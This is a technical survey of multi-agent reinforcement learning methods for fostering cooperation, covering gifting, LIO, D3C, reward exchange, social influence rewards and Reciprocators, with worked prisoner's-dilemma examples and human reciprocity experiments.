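Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that zero-sum gifts cannot survive in a one-shot game. If agent i gives g<sub>i</sub> and the others divide their gifts equally, its payoff is

$$u_i = r_i - g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j.$$

The agent earns g<sub>i</sub> more by keeping its gift, whatever the others do. So no pure-strategy equilibrium includes gifts, and the equilibria of the original game stay the same. But gifts during training may affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

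Wang and colleagues tested this mainly in the stag hunt. Two agents that hunted together earned 2 each, an agent that foraged earned 1, and an agent that hunted alone lost 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version of the game. An agent could also give 10 to another agent. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with everyone hunting.

| Stag hunt | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
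| Hunting alone costs 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone costs 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone costs 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Cost of 6, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Cost of 6, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Cost of 6, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most when hunting alone led to a large loss, though even then most runs ended in foraging. Wang and colleagues explain the improvement as the result of gifts reducing the partner's risk from hunting. This cannot be right in a single round, because the agents choose their gifts and moves at the same time. A gift adds 10 to the partner's payoff whether the partner hunts or forages, so the difference between the payoffs of the two moves stays the same. Wang and colleagues also calculated the learning process with exact gradients, where the gifts an agent receives have no effect on its gradient.

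Only the giver's loss remains. An agent that often gives has a low average payoff, so both hunting and foraging without a gift have a positive advantage. The policy gradient then tends to strengthen whichever of the two the agent already uses more. When an agent that hunts alone loses 6, hunting is better than foraging only if the partner hunts more than 7/8 of the time, so most learners end up foraging. The giver's loss can keep an agent that starts out hunting from switching to foraging before its partner hunts too. It also strengthens foraging in agents that start out foraging, but most of those would have foraged anyway.

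A gift can change the recipient's incentives only if it depends on what the recipient does, which is possible in the ten-round game because each agent sees its partner's last move. Even then, the giver loses reward immediately but benefits only after the recipient has learned to respond, often many episodes later. A standard learning algorithm compares actions by the rewards that follow within an episode, so it accounts for the giver's loss but not the later benefit.

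### LIO: learning what to pay for

LIO, introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), addresses both difficulties. It gives each agent a second neural network, the incentive function, alongside its policy. This network takes the agent's observation and its co-players' chosen actions as input and outputs a payment to each co-player. Payments range from zero to a fixed maximum, which is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the other games.

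If η<sup>i</sup> stands for the parameters of agent i's incentive function, co-player j receives

$$r^j_{\text{total}} = r^j + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i, a^{-i}),$$

where r<sup>j</sup> is its extrinsic reward, o<sup>i</sup> is what agent i observes and a<sup>−i</sup> is the actions of the others. After an episode, the co-player takes an ordinary policy-gradient step,

$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta \sum_t G^j_t\,\nabla_{\theta^j}\log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t).$$

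Here β is agent j's learning rate and G<sup>j</sup><sub>t</sub> is its return from step t onwards, including payments. Agent j's new parameters therefore depend on what agent i paid.

The agents then play another episode with their updated policies. Agent i measures its own extrinsic return in that episode, J<sup>i</sup>, and adjusts its incentive function in the direction

$$\sum_{j \neq i}\bigl(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\bigr)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i \;-\; \alpha\,\nabla_{\eta^i}L^i.$$

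The first factor measures how the payments changed what the co-player learned, and the second measures how that change affected the payer's return. L<sup>i</sup> is the discounted sum of the payments, and α sets how heavily they are penalized.

This resembles LOLA's shaping term, but a LOLA agent must change its own moves to influence its co-player, while an LIO agent gives the co-player rewards through a separate channel. LIO also uses the co-player's actual update, which LOLA only predicts. In a test with two agents, a version of LIO that used the same episode to update both the co-player's policy and the incentives did worse and gave out more reward than necessary.

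The prisoner's dilemma shows how the process works. With Yang and colleagues' payoffs (−1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator), a player always gains 1 by defecting. If the payments are η<sub>C</sub> for cooperating and η<sub>D</sub> for defecting, the recipient's gradient is proportional to

$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1.$$

The recipient learns to cooperate once the giver rewards cooperation by over 1 more than defection. The recipient's cooperation is always worth 2 to the giver, so the giver's gradient raises η<sub>C</sub> and lowers η<sub>D</sub>. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation. Pairs that estimated their gradients from play came close to mutual cooperation.

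Against an ordinary policy-gradient learner, however, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its co-player for cooperating. Their combined extrinsic reward was close to −3, compared with −4 for mutual defection and −2 for mutual cooperation. An incentive of 1 would bring the recipient's total to −2, the same as under mutual defection, so the LIO agent can keep the whole gain, a result close to what an extortioner achieves.

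### Who bears the cost

LIO counts payments as a cost to the payer's incentive function but does not subtract them from the payer's reward. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not be penalized for a cost it does not control. The cost had a weight of zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.0001 in Clean Up, so a payment of 2 in Clean Up counted as 0.0002. A small weight is also practical because a high one drives payments to zero before anyone has learned their effect. With a weight of zero, however, the payer has no reason to stop paying when payments are useless.

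A selfish agent could still profit from paying its co-player if it bore the full cost. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defecting agent gains 4 if its co-player switches from defecting to cooperating, and it needs to pay only slightly more than 1 to make that switch worthwhile. A cooperating agent gains 3 from the same switch and must pay slightly more than 2. Payments in this game can therefore be profitable without a low cost weight, though a low weight makes them easier to learn. It is unclear from the Clean Up results whether the same is true there.

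Tang and colleagues' adaptive fines punish harmful actions instead of rewarding helpful ones. With either method, the agent acts to protect or increase its own reward. An agent can give up less reward by fining than by paying, because a co-player that cooperates is never fined but may have to be paid every time. But the threat of a fine can also leave a co-player worse off than under mutual defection. In the standard game, a large enough fine for defecting would make a co-player cooperate with a defector for a payoff of 0. By contrast, a payment that covers what the co-player loses by cooperating leaves it at least as well off as before.

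### Escape Room and Clean Up

Yang and colleagues designed the Escape Room game so that at least one agent has to accept a loss. Agents start between a lever and a door, and the door opens only when enough agents are at the lever. An agent that leaves through the open door gets a reward of 10 and ends the game, while an agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the highest possible total reward is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents and two needed at the lever, it is 8.

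Over 20 runs, LIO groups came close to both totals. Ordinary policy-gradient agents ended with negative totals because they either stayed put or went straight to a closed door. Adding a gifting action to policy gradient or to LOLA sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs. LIO also succeeded, more slowly, when each agent had to estimate its co-players' policies from their behaviour, but it still needed to know their observations and rewards. LIO also solved a five-agent version of the game.

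In an asymmetric version, only one agent could use the door and the other could only pull the lever. A LIO agent at the door and an ordinary learner at the lever reached a total reward near 9. When LOLA with a gifting action replaced LIO, the pair found the solution in two of 20 runs. However, an agent that shapes an ordinary learner through payments can underpay it. In the LIO pairing, the learner at the lever averaged less than zero even counting its payments, although it could have had zero by doing nothing. It had learned to pull the lever early in training, and as it explored less, it kept pulling even when the payment no longer covered the cost.

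Yang and colleagues tested Clean Up with two agents on small maps, using 50-step episodes and no penalty beam. The agents could not turn around, so they had to go to the river to clean it. In five runs on each map, LIO pairs collected more apples than ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents and performed almost as well as a central controller that maximised the joint reward. In the LIO pairs, one agent cleaned the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary learners also cleaned, but then competed for the apples.

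The researchers paired the reward-giving agent with scripted agents to see what it had learned to reward. Up to about episode 35,000, it gave considerably more reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000, it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it no longer saw misses to compare with successful cleaning. A learned incentive can therefore deteriorate after it has changed the recipient's behavior, unless the recipient keeps exploring.

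### D3C: giving away shares of reward

A payer can avoid having to recognise helpful actions by giving its co-player a share of its own reward. The co-player then gains from anything that benefits the payer. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, let agents learn these shares. After the transfers, agent i receives

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j A_{ji}\,r_j,$$

where A<sub>ji</sub> is the share of agent j's reward that goes to agent i. Each agent decides how to divide its own reward, and its shares add up to 1, so the transfers neither create nor destroy reward. Gemp and colleagues contrast this with LIO, where the source of the extra reward goes unexplained.

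Giving away a share of reward changes the recipient's objective more than the giver's. Suppose one agent in the standard prisoner's dilemma gives away slightly more than a quarter of its reward, while its co-player gives away nothing. The giver still does best by defecting, because all its payoffs shrink by the same proportion. The co-player now has a prosocial weight above 1/4, which is enough to make it cooperate with a defector. The giver keeps about 3.75, more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation, and the co-player gets about 1.25. A completely selfish agent may therefore have good reason to make its co-player care about its reward.

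D3C aims to make the whole group efficient. It measures inefficiency by the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. In one example, four drivers split evenly between two routes and each takes 65 minutes. When a new road opens between the routes, each driver does better by using it, whatever the others do, so they all use it and each takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/65, or about 1.23.

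Computing this ratio is impractical in most games, so Gemp and colleagues derive an upper bound that each agent can estimate as it learns. Under the resulting rule, an agent leaves its shares unchanged while its loss after transfers is falling and changes them when the loss rises. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes a random change to its shares for a trial period, then moves them in the opposite direction if its return fell during the trial. Agents start by keeping 99% of their reward.

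The drivers reached nearly the best possible travel time with this rule. In the Coin Game, D3C pairs approached the return of agents trained on total reward, but they sometimes went back to defecting for a while before cooperating again. In Clean Up with five agents, D3C increased both the group's return and individual agents' returns. Agents trained on the group's total always split into three that ate and two that cleaned, and the cleaners got nothing. D3C agents took turns, and all earned something.

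Gemp and colleagues also tried a more selfish rule, in which each agent judged its shares by its own loss, excluding transfers. It worked in a two-player prisoner's dilemma but failed with three, five and ten players. Self-interest may be enough to make sharing work between two agents, but this result gives little reason to expect that in larger groups.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses the same kind of transfer as D3C, but each agent estimates its social relationship with each co-player and uses that estimate to compute how much to give them.

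### How much reward agents must exchange

With reward exchange, agents agree in advance on a fixed share for everyone. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among its n − 1 co-players:

$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}R_j.$$

Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. With two agents, exchanging the remaining shares is equivalent to a prosocial reward that gives the other agent's reward a weight of (1 − s)/s. In the standard prisoner's dilemma this weight must exceed 2/3, so the self-interest level is 0.6.

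In larger games, researchers have to estimate the level by training agents. Willis and colleagues started with groups of agents trained only on their own rewards, then lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. They looked for the largest s at which the collective reward was not significantly below the best they had measured. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with seven agents in each game.

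| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents thus had to give away about 70% of their rewards in Commons Harvest and 75% in Clean Up. This share is divided among six co-players, so each co-player's reward counts only 0.4 times as much as the agent's own in Commons Harvest and 0.5 times as much in Clean Up. The boundaries are approximate because they are based on five seeds.

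These levels also depend on where training starts. Agents that began with policies learned alone, without experience of selfish co-players, learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s, though more slowly. The estimates therefore measure how much exchange is needed to draw agents out of established selfish behaviour, and less may be needed to prevent it.

Before the exchange in Clean Up, three agents in a recorded group cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full time and ate no apples, and its reward came from its share of the others' harvest. The recipient in a LIO pair also cleaned, but it received rewards that depended on its own actions.

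Reward exchange did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the group. Lowering s reduced the collective reward slightly. Willis and colleagues concluded that the game is not a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent benefits in the long run from eating those that reward everyone. Agents learned this only when they first trained in smaller groups. The others did poorly because they failed to learn what was in their own interest, and changing incentives does not fix that.

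### Where each method belongs

The payer's motive and the recipient's new objective can fall into different groups, so it helps to list them separately.

| Method | Payer's reason to pay | What the recipient comes to value |
|---|---|---|
| Gifting | To change what others do, if it learns that gifts have this effect | The gifts |
| LIO | To raise its own extrinsic return | Payments for particular actions |
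| D3C | To keep its loss after transfers from rising | The giver's reward |
| Reward exchange | To benefit from everyone's commitment to share | All co-players' rewards |

LIO belongs under other-influence. The agent giving rewards is selfish, and the recipient acts to earn them without coming to value the giver's welfare. Gifting belongs there too, because neither agent's objective includes the other's welfare. Unlike in LIO, the giver's learning algorithm cannot trace the effect of its gifts. Du and colleagues place gifting under other-regarding preferences because their definition covers agents that modify others' rewards, but LIO agents also modify others' rewards.

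D3C and reward exchange create other-regarding preferences, since each agent's objective depends on its co-players' rewards. Du and colleagues classify the exchange of fixed portions of reward as a contract because the agents must commit to it, but once the agents have committed, they learn as prosocial agents do. An agent that gives away part of its reward may still be selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent that gave away a quarter of its reward did so to influence its co-player, and it succeeded by giving the co-player an other-regarding preference.

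## Rewards for having influence: social influence and reciprocators

LIO agents and opponent shapers try to change their co-players' behavior to raise their own extrinsic return. A designer can also reward an agent for the influence itself. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) does this with an intrinsic reward that depends only on how much an agent's actions change its co-players' actions.

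### Measuring influence on actions

To calculate the reward, agent k asks what co-player j would have done if k had acted differently. It compares two probability distributions over j's action. One is j's policy given the action that k actually took. The other is j's policy averaged over everything k might have done in that situation, weighted by how likely k was to do it:

$$p(a_j \mid s_j) = \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\, p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j).$$

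The influence reward is the difference between the two distributions, added up over all co-players:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\bigr].$$

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) under the first distribution, P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The agent's total reward is α times its extrinsic reward plus β times c<sub>k</sub>.

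Suppose that the agent moves first, cooperates half the time, and has a co-player that copies its move with probability 0.9. On average the co-player cooperates half the time. If the agent cooperates, its influence reward is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

Defecting also earns an influence reward of 0.37. Either move would earn the same reward against a co-player that did the opposite of the agent's move 90% of the time. The agent would earn zero if the co-player ignored its moves.

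If the agent instead cooperates 90% of the time, the co-player's average probability of cooperating rises to 0.82. Cooperating then changes that probability little and earns the agent only 0.025, while a rare defection earns 1.24. The agent's average influence reward falls to 0.15. If it always cooperated, it would earn no influence reward, even if the co-player would defect as soon as the agent stopped.

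Jaques and colleagues prove that this average, the expected influence reward, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. They reward each action for its own effect because this should help the agent learn which of its actions are influential.

### Results in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

The method has three versions. In the basic version, some agents receive the influence reward and act first, and the others see those actions before choosing their own. Calculating the reward requires direct access to the other agents' policies. In the second version, agents influence one another through messages. In the third, each agent trains a network to predict its co-players' next actions and uses these predictions to calculate its influence on the co-players it can see. This version requires no access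 to other agents' policies or rewards.

The table gives the final collective reward of groups of five. The figures for inequity aversion come from Hughes and colleagues' earlier experiments.

| Method | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
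| Influence with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than selfish training, but none did better than inequity aversion in both games. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that could see their co-players' actions but had no influence reward. These agents did better than ordinary A3C agents but worse than agents with the reward, so the extra information explains only part of the basic version's success.

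Two caveats apply to the scores. In Commons Harvest, the researchers discarded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because sustainable harvesting is easier with one fewer harvester. In the best basic setting for Clean Up, the influenced agents also received the influence reward, so that result comes partly from rewarding agents for responding to others.

### Why influence led to cooperation

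Jaques and colleagues hypothesised that mutual information between actions would encourage coordination. They then watched recordings of successful groups to see how agents gained influence. In one Clean Up group, a single agent had the influence reward. It moved only when it was going after an apple, while the others wandered, so the others could tell from its movements whether apples had grown outside their field of view. When it stayed still, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that there were no apples yet. The researchers compare this signalling to the waggle dance of bees.

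In the communication experiment, agents have a separate channel for such signals. At each step, every agent sends one symbol, which the others see at the next step. One part of each agent's network chooses movements and learns only from extrinsic reward. Another part chooses symbols and learns from their influence, in some settings together with extrinsic reward. In Clean Up, the best setting gave the part that chooses symbols no extrinsic reward. In both games, agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents with the same channel but no influence reward, and earned more collectively for most of training.

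Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to help the listener. A listener can ignore a message, and because its movements are trained on its own extrinsic reward, it should respond only to messages that help it earn more. Listeners responded selectively, with above-average influence in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Commons Harvest. Some of this correlation may arise because agents learned everything better in some settings.

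Even if messages help the listener, they may not help the group. A message that reveals an untouched patch in Commons Harvest can help the listener strip it. A threat to fine an agent unless it cleans the river is also useful information to that agent. The argument explains why listeners would pay attention, but for cooperation, what they learn must also lead them to benefit others.

### What else cooperation requires

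*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward encourages an agent to affect others whether or not the effect benefits the agent or its targets. In a small test by Jaques and colleagues, one agent was trapped in a box, and another could either open the box or keep eating apples that never ran out. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. But the reward for opening it came from the change in the trapped agent's behaviour, so the other agent would have had much the same incentive to open the box even if the freed agent then fined it.

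The influence reward can work against cooperation. In the example above, with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the agent earns an average of 2.7 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting, because its co-player usually copies it, so a selfish agent would always cooperate. But with α = 1 and β at about 1.07, the agent would settle at defecting a tenth of the time, because the extra influence from a rare defection makes up for the lost payoff.

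For influence to produce cooperation, co-players must have a reason to respond, and their responses must benefit the group. Both conditions seem to hold for signals about apples in Clean Up, which help a cleaner decide when to leave the river. It must also be harder to gain influence by harmful means, such as threatening others with the penalty beam, than by helpful ones. The designer must also find a suitable weight, β, for the influence reward. The best values ranged from about 0.15 to 4.8 across the games and versions, and the researchers increased the weight gradually during training. They acknowledge that cooperation may depend on the task and on this weight. The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same warning about intrinsic rewards in general and calls the weight very challenging to tune.

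Cuervo and Alzate (2020) provide some independent support for the approach. In *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, they added mutual information between actions to agents' objectives and found that it promoted cooperation in a social dilemma. They assumed that highly correlated actions are a feature of cooperative systems, but agents that retaliate against each other also have correlated actions. The reward has a clearer purpose when agents already share a goal, because influence then only has to help them coordinate. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, agents receive a similar reward for affecting one another's next states, in addition to a common team reward.

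### Reciprocators: returning help and harm

Zhou and colleagues object that KL divergence measures how much a co-player's behaviour changes but not whether the change is useful. The agents they propose, called Reciprocators, measure influence on returns instead. The value influence of agent i on agent j is

$$VI_{i \to j} = Q_j(s, a) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i' \sim \pi_i}\bigl[Q_j(s, a_{-i}, a_i')\bigr].$$

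The first term is j's expected return given everyone's actions. The second is the return j could expect if i had acted as it usually does and all the other agents' actions had stayed the same. Value influence is therefore positive when i's action helps j more than i's usual behaviour would. It is close to the measure of niceness that the imitator agents in Eccles and colleagues' work try to match.

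A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of the help it has received minus the help it has given:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + VI_{\text{co-player} \to \text{self}} - VI_{\text{self} \to \text{co-player}}.$$

Its intrinsic reward at each step is

$$B_{t-1}\cdot VI_{\text{self} \to \text{co-player}}.$$

The Reciprocator earns intrinsic reward by helping its co-player when the balance is positive and by punishing it when the balance is negative. Punishment earns reward because both factors are then negative, so their product is positive.

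Suppose that both players in the standard prisoner's dilemma have been cooperating half the time, and consider only the payoffs of the current round. When one player cooperates, a co-player who also cooperates gets 1.5 more than its average payoff for cooperating, and when the first player defects, the co-player gets 1.5 less. If the co-player defects instead, it gets 2 more than its average payoff for defecting when the first player cooperates and 2 less when the first player defects.

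If the Reciprocator cooperates and its co-player defects, the balance falls from 0 to −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. If the co-player then cooperates in the next round, the Reciprocator's intrinsic reward is 5.25 for defecting and −5.25 for cooperating. Defecting once returns the balance to −3.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 0. If instead the Reciprocator was the one that defected, the balance is 3.5, and it earns intrinsic reward for cooperating. But if both players keep defecting, they harm each other equally, so a negative balance never changes and the Reciprocator continues to earn reward for punishing until its co-player cooperates.

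Reciprocators influence a co-player's learning by changing the returns that follow its actions. An ordinary learner that helps a Reciprocator earns more afterwards, so it learns to value helpful actions. The Reciprocator also uses an ordinary learning algorithm and learns alongside its co-player. It doesn't need LOLA's predicted learning step or M-FOS's meta-game, but it must observe the co-player's rewards.

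### Results for Reciprocators

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact returns, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2.

| Pairing | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator and Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and naive | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator and M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
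| M-FOS and naive | −0.65 | −1.88 |

The Reciprocator came close to mutual cooperation with every co-player. M-FOS exploited it only slightly, although M-FOS had trained beforehand over many runs. The naive learner did much better against the Reciprocator than against M-FOS.

In the Coin Game, a naive PPO learner playing with a Reciprocator learned to collect more coins of the learner's own colour, while its total number of coins stayed high. Both agents earned positive rewards. M-FOS mostly took coins before the learner could reach them, so the learner collected far fewer. Two Reciprocators averaged a reward of about 8 per 32 steps, compared with a reported 2 or so for LOLA when it had to model its co-player. That comparison is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues give the penalty for losing a coin as 1 in one place and 2 in another.

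They also concede that giving both agents an intrinsic reward could be seen as turning the dilemma into a cooperative game. They reply that the reward encourages agents to shape each other and does not reward cooperation for its own sake. The objection applies less to the results against naive learners, because only one of the two agents has the added reward.

When the researchers estimated returns from sampled games, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. They explain that as a naive learner becomes predictable, its cooperation comes to be expected and no longer counts as help. The balance stops growing, extrinsic reward starts to dominate, and the Reciprocator defects. This harms the learner, which starts defecting too, and the resulting changes in the balance lead the Reciprocator to cooperate again. The influence reward has a similar weakness, since an agent that always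 cooperates earns nothing for influence.

Training the estimates of usual behaviour on earlier episodes slows this effect and makes the estimates harder for a co-player to manipulate. The designer must still choose the weight of the reciprocal reward by hand. Zhou and colleagues used a weight of 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the Coin Game, and *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) keeps both values when it uses Reciprocators as a baseline. Zhou and colleagues tested only two-player games, so it is unclear how well an agent could keep separate balances with several co-players.

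### Influence and repayment as motives

Du and colleagues list social influence under other-influence, and the agent does consider how its actions affect what others do. But a LOLA agent seeks influence as a means to extrinsic reward, while an agent with the influence reward seeks it as an end. The influence reward resembles an other-regarding preference because it also adds to the agent's objective. It does not fit that group either, because it does not depend on how well co-players do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* defines a social preference as a term that depends on how the other agents are doing, which would exclude the influence reward.

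*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) attributes cooperation either to its benefits for the agent or to the agent valuing others' utility as an end in itself. Under this division, a desire for influence would have to count as self-regarding, even though it concerns other agents' behaviour.

Reciprocators, which appeared after Du and colleagues' review, come closer to having other-regarding preferences. Their intrinsic reward depends on the co-player's expected return, much like a prosocial reward whose weight is the current balance. But the weight can be negative, in which case a Reciprocator is rewarded for harming its co-player. It values the co-player's welfare only as repayment, and the designer adds this motive to change what the co-player learns.

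Agents can learn to reciprocate without a built-in motive to do so. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) trains agents without intrinsic rewards by calculating how each action affects the agent's own later rewards through its reputation with others. Advantage Alignment also starts from a selfish objective, but it derives a rule much like the Reciprocator's, in which the agent's recent gains or losses set the weight on its co-player's advantage. An agent that has only learned that reciprocating increases its own rewards could therefore behave much like one with a built-in motive to reciprocate.

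## What separates the two groups, and where the line fails

A Reciprocator repays help because its designer rewards it for doing so, while an Advantage Alignment agent repays help because this raises its own return. If the two behave alike, putting them in different groups may not be useful.

### Different reasons for cooperating

One answer is that the first group explains cooperation by a change in agents' goals, while the second explains it by the foresight with which agents pursue their existing goals. Du and colleagues note that much of this research examines how cooperation can arise and last among self-interested agents, with a preference for the simplest sufficient assumptions. A prosocial reward explains little in this respect, because it builds in the concern for others that needs explaining. LOLA explains more, since its agents arrive at tit-for-tat from self-interest and a prediction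 of what the co-player will learn.

The two explanations also predict different behavior when the co-player cannot respond. In a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a prosocial weight of 1 cooperates and a selfish agent defects, however good its foresight. Over many rounds against a co-player that always cooperates and never learns, the prosocial agent keeps cooperating and gets 3 per round, while the selfish agent defects and gets 5. Selfish agents defected in this way when Madhushani and colleagues trained them against frozen prosocial partners.

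A co-player with a frozen policy can still respond to the agent, though. A frozen tit-for-tat player copies the agent's last move, so a selfish agent does best by cooperating with it. The prediction requires a co-player whose moves do not depend on what the agent does.

A known last round has a similar effect. Over ten undiscounted rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting only in the last round earns 32. If both players reason this way, both defect in the last round. Cooperating in the ninth round then brings no later reward, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent with a prosocial weight above 2/3 cooperates in all ten rounds.

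All this concerns what agents learn when they train in the situation described. A network that learned to reciprocate in long games may still cooperate in a single-round game, because its training never rewarded it for acting differently there.

### Intrinsic and instrumental reciprocity in people

Economists have tried to separate the same explanations in human subjects. They call reciprocity intrinsic when people return kindness for its own sake, and instrumental when people are kind in order to receive kindness later.

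Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, designed a repeated "veto game" to distinguish these motives from each other and from altruism. Each round offers the two players a random pair of payoffs. The sum is always positive, but one player's payoff may be negative. If both players approve, they receive the payoffs, and if either vetoes, both get zero. A player who approves a loss therefore makes a sacrifice for the other.

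A made-up example shows how the motives differ. Suppose that every round offers one player −2 and the other 5, with equal chances of being on either side. An altruist approves the loss if its weight on the other's payoff is at least 2/5, whatever has happened before. An intrinsic reciprocator approves it if the other player has made such sacrifices in the past, even if the game is about to end. A selfish player approves it only to keep the exchange of favours going. This exchange is worth an average of 1.5 per round to each player. If a veto would end it for good, approving pays when

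$$2 \le \frac{1.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{4}{7}.$$

Cabral and colleagues found that their subjects' sacrifices were broadly consistent with selfish, forward-looking reciprocity. Past kindness also affected behaviour, but more subtly than through simple repayment.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, measured altruism separately with a dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who cannot respond. The amount given is therefore a rough measure of the weight w. The subjects also played a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player's intended move sometimes goes wrong. Generous dictators cooperated more when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium, but generosity did not predict cooperation when it was an equilibrium. The distinction between the groups implies this pattern, because concern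 for others should matter most where self-interest gives no reason to cooperate.

Inequity aversion and concern for the total payoff explained none of the common strategies better than the pursuit of money did. Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to maximise their long-term payoffs, and that altruism is not a major source of the differences in how they play. The correlation can only reveal motives that vary between people, so it would miss any altruism that all the subjects shared equally.

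Two further experiments suggest that the separation is less clean. In *You always meet twice*, subjects played two rounds of a trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenters multiply it, and the other player decides how much to return. Some pairs knew that they would play again, while others learned of the second game only after the first. Subjects anticipated instrumental reciprocity, but they also rewarded intrinsic reciprocity, so people who returned money without expecting a second game profited when there was one.

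In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens designed repeated games in which reciprocating only when there will be further interaction lowers a selfish player's payoff, whatever that player believes about the other. It was still one of the most common cooperative strategies people used. A player with foresight would not have used it in these games, so cooperation that stops when the relationship ends is not necessarily the result of foresight.

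### The same threshold for concern and for patience

The two groups are also mathematically similar in the prisoner's dilemma. The minimum weight w at which a prosocial agent cooperates with a cooperator equals the minimum discount factor γ at which a selfish agent cooperates with tit-for-tat. Both are (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

An agent can have some of both motives. Suppose that it puts a weight w on its co-player's reward, discounts the future by γ, and considers defecting once against tit-for-tat. In the round of the defection, the agent gains 2 and its co-player loses 3. In the next round, the agent loses 3 and its co-player gains 2. The defection does not pay if

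$$3w + 3\gamma - 2w\gamma \ge 2.$$

Swapping w and γ leaves this condition unchanged, so concern and patience are interchangeable here. An agent with w = 0.3 and γ = 0.5 cooperates but would stop if either value were zero, so an observer could not attribute its cooperation to one motive.

The thresholds match only because the two players have equal stakes. If we double the co-player's payoffs, the agent's defection lowers the co-player's payoff by 6 instead of 3, and the prosocial threshold falls to 1/3. The selfish agent still needs a discount factor of 2/3, because retaliation still lowers its own payoff by 3. Researchers could therefore test for other-regarding preferences by changing only the co-player's payoffs and retraining the agent. The test would be less informative for LOLA, because doubling the payoffs also makes a naive co-player take larger learning steps, which doubles LOLA's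 shaping term.

### The same gradient with a different weight

The learning rules overlap in a similar way. A prosocial reward adds the co-player's advantage A<sup>2</sup> to the agent's own, A<sup>1</sup>, with a fixed weight w. In Advantage Alignment the weight is βγS, where S is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* takes this comparison further. If b is the average value of S, the modified advantage for two players is

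$$A^1 + \beta\gamma b\,A^2 + \beta\gamma\,(S - b)\,A^2.$$

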